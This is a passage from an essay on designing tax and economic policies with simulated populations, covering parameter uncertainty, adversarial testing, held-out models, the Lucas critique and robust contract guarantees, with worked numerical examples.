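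Suppose the bank's estimates are a = 10 and b = −1, and that inflation and unemployment have both been about 5 per cent. The bank might consider a = 11 or b = −0.8 plausible on its own. But together they predict unemployment of 7 per cent when inflation is 5 per cent, which is not what the bank has observed. A line with a = 11 would need a steeper slope, b = −1.2, to fit.

The problem gets worse as the number of parameters grows. With ten uncorrelated parameters, each allowed to vary by two standard errors, a corner of the resulting box is 6.3 standard errors from the centre. A joint 95 per cent region extends only about 4.3 standard errors in any direction, so the worst case can lie far outside what the data support even when the parameters are uncorrelated.

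The designer can avoid this by drawing complete sets of parameters from their joint posterior distribution. The bootstrap has the same advantage, because each refit estimates all the parameters from the same resampled data. If some ranges come from surveys or theory, the designer can run the simulator under existing taxes and discard combinations that produce working hours, savings or incomes unlike those on record.

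### Adversaries that stay close to recorded behaviour

An adversary will choose implausible combinations if they lower the designer's score. Zhao and colleagues limited their adversarial taxpayers by what each could gain from behaving differently. That limit does not make the taxpayers' behaviour realistic, because a person may be nearly indifferent between two strategies, one of which nobody has ever used.

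Another option is to penalize the adversary for departing from recorded human behaviour. Let H(a) be the frequency with which people chose action a, and let W(a) be the designer's welfare when they do. The adversary chooses probabilities P(a) to minimize

Σ P(a) W(a) + c · Σ P(a) log( P(a)/H(a) ),

where c is the strength of the penalty. This is the penalty version of the robust control problem that Hansen and colleagues describe, with a model of recorded behaviour as the nominal model. The solution is

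P(a) ∝ H(a) · exp(−W(a)/c).

Suppose 10 per cent of people in the records evade a tax, and each evader lowers the designer's welfare by 20 units. With c = 5, the adversary raises evasion to 86 per cent, which is hardly believable. With c = 20 it raises evasion to 23 per cent, and with c = 43 to 15 per cent.

The detection-error probability can help a designer choose c. If the records cover 100 people, a test that compares 10 per cent evasion with 23 per cent is wrong only about 4 per cent of the time, while a test that compares 10 per cent with 15 per cent is wrong about 22 per cent of the time. A designer who wanted an adversary that is hard to distinguish from the people in the records would therefore choose a c closer to 43 than to 20.

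For more complicated behaviour, H could be a network trained to imitate people. Koster and colleagues trained such networks for their investment game, but used them as ordinary players, not adversaries. The network must imitate people accurately in the situations that the new policy creates, which is hard to guarantee.

Another drawback of the penalty is that the adversary can never use a tax dodge that nobody in the records used, because H(a) is zero for that action. The designer could give unrecorded actions a small probability, but would have to decide which actions to include and how likely to make them.

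### Widening the range during training

Automatic domain randomization, a method from robotics, adjusts the range of each simulator parameter during training. Each range starts narrow, and the program regularly tests the controller with one parameter at its limit. The program moves that limit outwards if the controller does well enough and inwards if it does badly. This way, the controller doesn't face very difficult simulators before it has learned to handle easier ones.

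The final range depends on where the policy performs well enough, which may not match the range that is plausible. Suppose the flat-tax designer starts with elasticities from 0.2 to 1, and raises the upper limit as long as a single rate can collect at least 80 per cent of the attainable revenue at both ends. The upper limit stops at about 1.9, because no flat rate meets the target over a wider range. The calculation uses no evidence about whether people could respond more strongly than that. A designer therefore still needs evidence or expert judgment to set an outer limit. If the range stops short of that limit, this is a warning that the policy may perform poorly for some plausible responses.

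### Testing on models left out of training

A designer can also set aside some behavioural models, choose the policy without them, and then measure how well it performs on them, as Levin and Williams did with five models of the economy.

With only a few models, the designer can leave out each in turn. The table applies this to the three elasticities, using an equal-weight average over the other two to choose the rate.

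| Elasticity left out | Rate chosen | Share of attainable revenue at that elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.705 | 17% |

The last row shows that a designer who wrongly left out e = 3 would lose most of the attainable revenue. It does not show how likely that elasticity is, but it does show where better evidence would be most valuable.

The models left out of training should differ in kind from those used in it. Testing with a new value of e shows whether the policy still works when people respond more or less strongly, but not whether it works when they misunderstand their marginal rate or copy their neighbours. Models built by separate research groups are more likely to differ in such ways, although they may still share assumptions common in the field.

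The test also becomes weaker if the designer keeps adjusting the family until the policy does well on the models left out, because those models have then become part of the training process. Zhao and colleagues' choice of ε had a version of this problem. A designer can avoid it by using one group of models to choose the width of the family and keeping another group for a single final test.

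## Whether a family of models answers the Lucas critique

A designer can check the width of a family of models only against how people behaved under past policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that such evidence can't show how people will behave under a different policy, because their behaviour depends partly on the policy they expect. He was writing about the large statistical models that governments then used to compare economic policies, but the argument applies equally to simulated populations.

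### The critique in one equation

Marcellino and Salmon (2002), in *Robust Decision Theory and the Lucas Critique*, give a short standard version. Suppose firms plan next year's investment according to the subsidy they expect:

y(t+1) = γ E[x(t+1)] + ε(t+1),

where x is the subsidy and y is investment, both as differences from their usual levels. The number γ is how strongly firms respond to an expected subsidy, and ε is chance. The subsidy follows the rule

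x(t+1) = λ x(t) + v(t+1),

so a fraction λ of this year's subsidy carries over to next year, and v is a surprise. Firms that know the rule expect λx(t), which gives

y(t+1) = θ x(t) + ε(t+1), with θ = λγ.

An economist who compares past subsidies with later investment estimates θ. If γ = 2 and λ = 0.5, θ is 1, and a subsidy of 10 raises investment by 10 the next year. If the government makes its subsidies more persistent, with λ = 0.9, θ becomes 1.8 and the same subsidy raises investment by 18. Firms respond to an expected subsidy as before, but they now expect more of the current subsidy to last.

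A designer who randomizes θ between 0.8 and 1.2 will miss this change. If the designer instead draws γ between 1.6 and 2.4 and lets the simulated firms re-optimize, θ ranges from 1.44 to 2.16 under the new rule, which includes 1.8. Under the old rule, both families give the same range, 0.8 to 1.2, so the designer can't tell from records of that period which family to use.

Lucas's example of a tax credit for buying equipment shows how large the error can be. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by treating each one as permanent. But a government that uses a credit to fight a recession wants firms to see it as temporary, so that they buy equipment sooner. Lucas calculated that the effect of switching on a credit is proportional to

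1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ),

where r is the cost of capital and δ is the rate at which equipment wears out. If a credit is in force, p is the probability that it will continue next year. If there is none, q is the probability that one will start.

With r = 0.14 and δ = 0.15, the expression equals 0.29 for an unexpected permanent credit. It equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much, if credits last one year and are then absent for five years on average. If credits are frequent but never last, the effect is about seven times that of the permanent credit. A designer who randomized the standard estimate between half and double would miss both cases. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought the ratio of 4.5 would probably be somewhat smaller if they took longer.

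In *Rational expectations forecasts from nonrational models*, Paul Anderson let expectations respond to policy in two existing models of the American economy. His simulations of different rates of money growth suggested that the problem Lucas raised "may be of great quantitative importance". Because the simulations compare two assumptions about expectations, they show how much the choice of assumption matters but not which assumption is right.

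### What re-optimizing agents capture

Lucas and Thomas Sargent expected people's preferences and the technology available to them to stay the same when policy changed, so they proposed modelling these and deriving behaviour from them. In the subsidy example, an economist who observes θ = 1 and λ = 0.5 can infer that γ = 2 and correctly predict that θ will be 1.8 under the new rule.

This inference assumes that firms forecast correctly. Firms that habitually invested one unit for every unit of last year's subsidy would leave the same records, but their θ would still be 1 after the change. To tell the two kinds of firm apart, the economist would need records from a time when λ was different.

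Simulators with learning agents apply the same remedy. Zheng and colleagues claimed that the AI Economist addresses the critique this way, and Evans and colleagues made the same claim for ADAGE in 2025. But people's preferences and ways of forecasting may also change with the policy, and people may find options that the simulator lacks.

Even with fixed preferences, the agents must finish adapting before the designer can trust their response. Evans and colleagues aim for an approximate equilibrium and don't guarantee that training reaches one. If the simulated firms had moved only halfway to their new behaviour, the designer would see a θ of 1.4 instead of 1.8. The designer can check for this by freezing the policy and training the agents further to see whether their behaviour still changes.

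Real people may also take years to adapt. During that time, firms might believe that λ is anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9, so a designer who draws γ between 1.6 and 2.4 should prepare for values of θ from 0.8 to 2.16. Lucas thought economists could hope to predict responses only to rule changes that the public had discussed and understood. If a government changes policy through a series of unexplained decisions, people learn the new pattern gradually and unpredictably. He concluded that policymakers must explain their policies to citizens if they want to forecast how citizens will respond. A policy is harder to explain when it is a neural network than when it is a short tax table.

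### Preferences and expectations that change with policy

Suppose a dependable subsidy makes managers more willing to take risks, so that γ rises from 2 to 3 as λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Then θ becomes 2.7, well above the range of 1.44 to 2.16. Re-optimizing agents can't produce this response if the programmer has fixed their preferences for the whole simulation.

The designer could add it by making γ depend on the policy, for example

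γ = 2 + k(λ − 0.5),

with k drawn between 0 and 2.5. Under the new rule, θ then ranges from 1.8 to 2.7. But every value of k gives θ = 1 under the old rule, so the existing records contain no information about k. Evidence would have to come from experiments, other countries or periods with different policies. Lucas himself expected one of his behavioural parameters to be reasonably stable only across economies at a similar level of development.

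People can also change how they forecast. Levin and Williams's ensemble includes a model where people forecast correctly and one where they extrapolate from past inflation, but people never switch between the two methods. They might switch if a central bank repeatedly broke its promises. A rule that works in both models offers some protection, but neither model shows what would happen during the switch.

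### Policy changes that people already expect

Lucas and Sargent wrote in 1978 that the models then in use were "of no value in guiding policy". Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, thought this went much too far and called the critique a "cautionary footnote" to the usual methods. He argued that permanent changes of policy rule are rare, and that most changes are political swings that the public knows to be reversible and already takes into account.

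Suppose that in the subsidy example λ can switch between 0.5 and 0.9, and that firms know both the current value and the chance of a switch next year.

| Chance of a switch each year | θ while λ is 0.5 | θ while λ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| 10% | 1.08 | 1.72 |
| 50% | 1.40 | 1.40 |

If a coin toss decides each year's policy, an estimate made under the old policy remains correct after a switch. If the chance of a switch each year is 10 per cent, most of the error remains for an economist who has seen only one of the two policies.

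Sims's answer is to use a record long enough to include both. He compares the problem with predicting how a tax on peanuts would affect their price. If governments have often changed this tax for reasons unrelated to peanuts, an economist can estimate its effect directly, without modelling buyers and sellers separately. If nobody has taxed peanuts, the economist needs a theory of how buyers and sellers would respond. Similarly, a model can forecast the effects of policy without describing how people form expectations, provided the record contains enough similar policies.

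Sims therefore treats the critique as a special case of the danger of extrapolating beyond the data. He adds that a policy can be unprecedented even if every step looks ordinary. If past quarterly changes were random, twelve quarterly increases of 3 per cent in a row would be unprecedented, although a single one would not.

The experiments with real players support his emphasis on a varied record. Koster and colleagues' virtual players had learned from many different rules, whereas Kar and colleagues' misleading model of poachers had learned from a single patrol.

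Sims's argument helps least with the kind of policy a machine is likely to propose. A program that compares billions of tax schedules may choose one unlike any that people have lived under. Sims accepts that policymakers should be sceptical of radically new policies because their effects are so uncertain. Lucas found new policies just as difficult to assess, since firms had no earlier experience from which to judge how long an American tax credit introduced in 1962 would last.

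The remedy proposed by Lucas and Sargent has a related problem. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that the remedy is vulnerable to the critique's own logic. The usual calculation compares firms that are sure λ will always be 0.5 with firms that are sure it will always be 0.9. But if the government can change λ, rational firms would not be sure that it will stay the same. Grossman proposes also modelling how governments choose their policies. A designer can similarly train the agents on policies that change, but must then decide how often they change.

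Sims also warned against treating rational, well-informed citizens as a cautious assumption. The assumption would be cautious in a zero-sum game, but a government generally wants its citizens to do well, so their mistakes can make a policy turn out much worse than predicted. A family of models in which every agent fully understands the policy is therefore incomplete, however widely the agents' preferences vary.

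Many economists drew a different lesson from the critique. Sims recalls in *Monetary Policy Models* that they took it to mean that the month-to-month choice of interest rates was trivial or irrelevant, and that economists should study only permanent rules.

### When people follow robust rules themselves

Marcellino and Salmon argue that fully rational people have already planned for every policy they can imagine, so a new policy gives them no reason to revise their plans. But the same plan can produce different behaviour under a different policy. If firms always expected subsidies to persist at the current rate, θ would still rise from 1 to 1.8. Marcellino and Salmon accept in a note that a model may be poorly estimated if past policies varied too little, which leaves a designer who has to choose a policy from those data with the same problem.

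Their more original argument is that people may protect themselves against policy uncertainty the way robust designers do. They use H-infinity control, an engineering method that limits the greatest effect a disturbance can have. Suppose firms know only that λ lies between 0.5 and 0.9, and want to minimize their largest possible error. They will act as if θ were 1.4, halfway between 1 and 1.8, whichever value of λ the government chooses. An economist's estimate of θ under the old policy would then still be correct under the new one.

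People could also follow a stable rule by correcting their mistakes as they go. Suppose a worker wants a certain take-home income and a new tax halves what they keep from each hour of work. If they kept the hours they had calculated under the old tax, they would take home half their target. If they add hours for as long as their income is below the target, they can reach it without learning the new tax rate. Engineers call this integral action. The worker's hours double, but the rule for adjusting them stays the same, so a simulator that contained that rule could predict the response.

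Marcellino and Salmon acknowledge that the critique still applies if the government chooses a policy outside the set that people prepared for. Whether the critique matters in practice then depends on how much robustness people build into their decisions, which the paper does not measure.

Another difficulty is that firms can learn. After several years with λ = 0.9, firms that still acted as if θ were 1.4 would be making a costly mistake that they could easily correct. Uncertainty gives them a reason to compromise at first, but much less reason to ignore what they have since observed.

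Caution alone does not make behaviour stable either. In Hansen and Sargent's account, people who distrust their model make forecasts with a distorted version of it, so their decisions still depend on the original model. Suppose firms allow for an error of 0.2 either way around the current value of λ. When λ is 0.5, they prepare for values between 0.3 and 0.7 and choose a θ of 1. When λ is 0.9, they prepare for values between 0.7 and 1.1 and choose a θ of 1.8. θ again changes by the full amount, even though the firms are robust under both policies. Marcellino and Salmon's result requires firms to consider the same set of possible policies after the policy changes as they did before.

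Sargent made a similar point in his 1999 comment on Laurence Ball's *Policy Rules for Open Economies*. He noted that a robust rule stays the same when the pattern of shocks changes within the permitted range, which partly contradicts the critique. But the rule changes when the model at the centre of that range changes, and Sargent calls this the version of the critique that survives. Hansen and Sargent later built models in which private citizens and policymakers both treat their own models as approximations.

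### What a perturbed model inherits

Sargent's comment also contains a warning for designers. Ball had calculated the best interest-rate rule for a small model of an open economy in which the public responds in a fixed way whatever rule the central bank adopts. Sargent recalculated the rule for a central bank that distrusts the model, and found that it should respond more strongly. At the highest level of doubt he tried, the response to output rose from 1.04 to 1.55.

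He pointed out, however, that this method represents every error in the model as a different pattern of shocks. The bank prepares for shocks that last longer or follow one another in an unexpected way, but they still spread through the economy exactly as the original model specifies. In Ball's model, inflation carries over fully from one period to the next. Sargent cited work by Robert King and Mark Watson showing that American inflation had been this persistent only for about the previous 25 years, under the monetary system of that period, and had been much less persistent under the earlier system. A rule that is robust to shocks in Ball's model would therefore depend on a degree of persistence that a change of policy might alter.

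The same is true of the subsidy example. However large or persistent ε is, θ is still 1, so an adversary must also be able to change γ or how firms forecast.

An ensemble of rival models offers more protection, as the monetary studies showed, but it has the same weakness if its models share the part that the policy would change. This problem remains in the 2026 proposals described earlier, which would train on several macroeconomic models or correct a simulator where policies exploit it.

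### Guarding against options that nobody has used yet

Suppose tax advisers could design a scheme that hides a client's income from the tax office for a fee of 40 per cent of that income. At a tax rate of 30 per cent, nobody would buy it, so it would not appear in the records. With an elasticity of 0.2, a government would expect a rate of 83 per cent to raise 0.582, as in the earlier flat-tax example, but the tax would raise nothing if everyone used the scheme.

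No value of the elasticity can reproduce this behaviour, because a single elasticity makes revenue change smoothly with the tax rate. Here revenue would fall from 0.353 at a rate of 39 per cent to zero at 41 per cent. Learning agents sometimes discover tactics that a simulator's rules happen to allow, as the builder agents in the AI Economist did when they shifted income between years. But they can't set up a company or move abroad if the program contains no such action.

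Robust contract theory can give guarantees without a list of the unknown options. The guarantees that Gabriel Carroll and Vairo derived cover even jobs and gambles that nobody has thought of, as long as the tax office can see the income they produce.

The guarantee fails if workers can hide income. The worker in the earlier example has a known job that pays $100 for effort they value at $20. At a tax rate of 55 per cent, they are $25 better off than with no job. If they could hide the income for $40, they would be $40 better off than with no job and would pay no tax. The government can restore a guarantee only by assuming that hiding income costs at least a certain share of it and keeping the tax rate at or below that share.

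| What the government allows for | Flat rate with the highest guarantee | Guaranteed revenue | Revenue if the worker keeps the known job |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the known job | 80% | $80 | $80 |
| any other job | 55% | $31 | $55 |
| any other job, and hiding income for at least 40% of it | 40% | $27 | $40 |
| any other job, and hiding income for at least 10% of it | 10% | $8 | $10 |

If hiding income were free, no tax rate would guarantee any revenue. Even without hidden income, a government that allows for every possible job collects $55 instead of $80, or 31 per cent less, if the known job is in fact the worker's only option.

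The guarantee also assumes that the known job will still exist at the same pay after the reform. This is reasonable when a single employer changes one worker's contract, but less certain when a national tax changes what millions of people do, because wages may fall and some employers may close.

The minimum cost of hiding income has the same problem as the estimated θ. A government could base it on what advisers charge today, but those prices depend on today's tax rates, and a higher rate would give advisers a reason to invent cheaper schemes.
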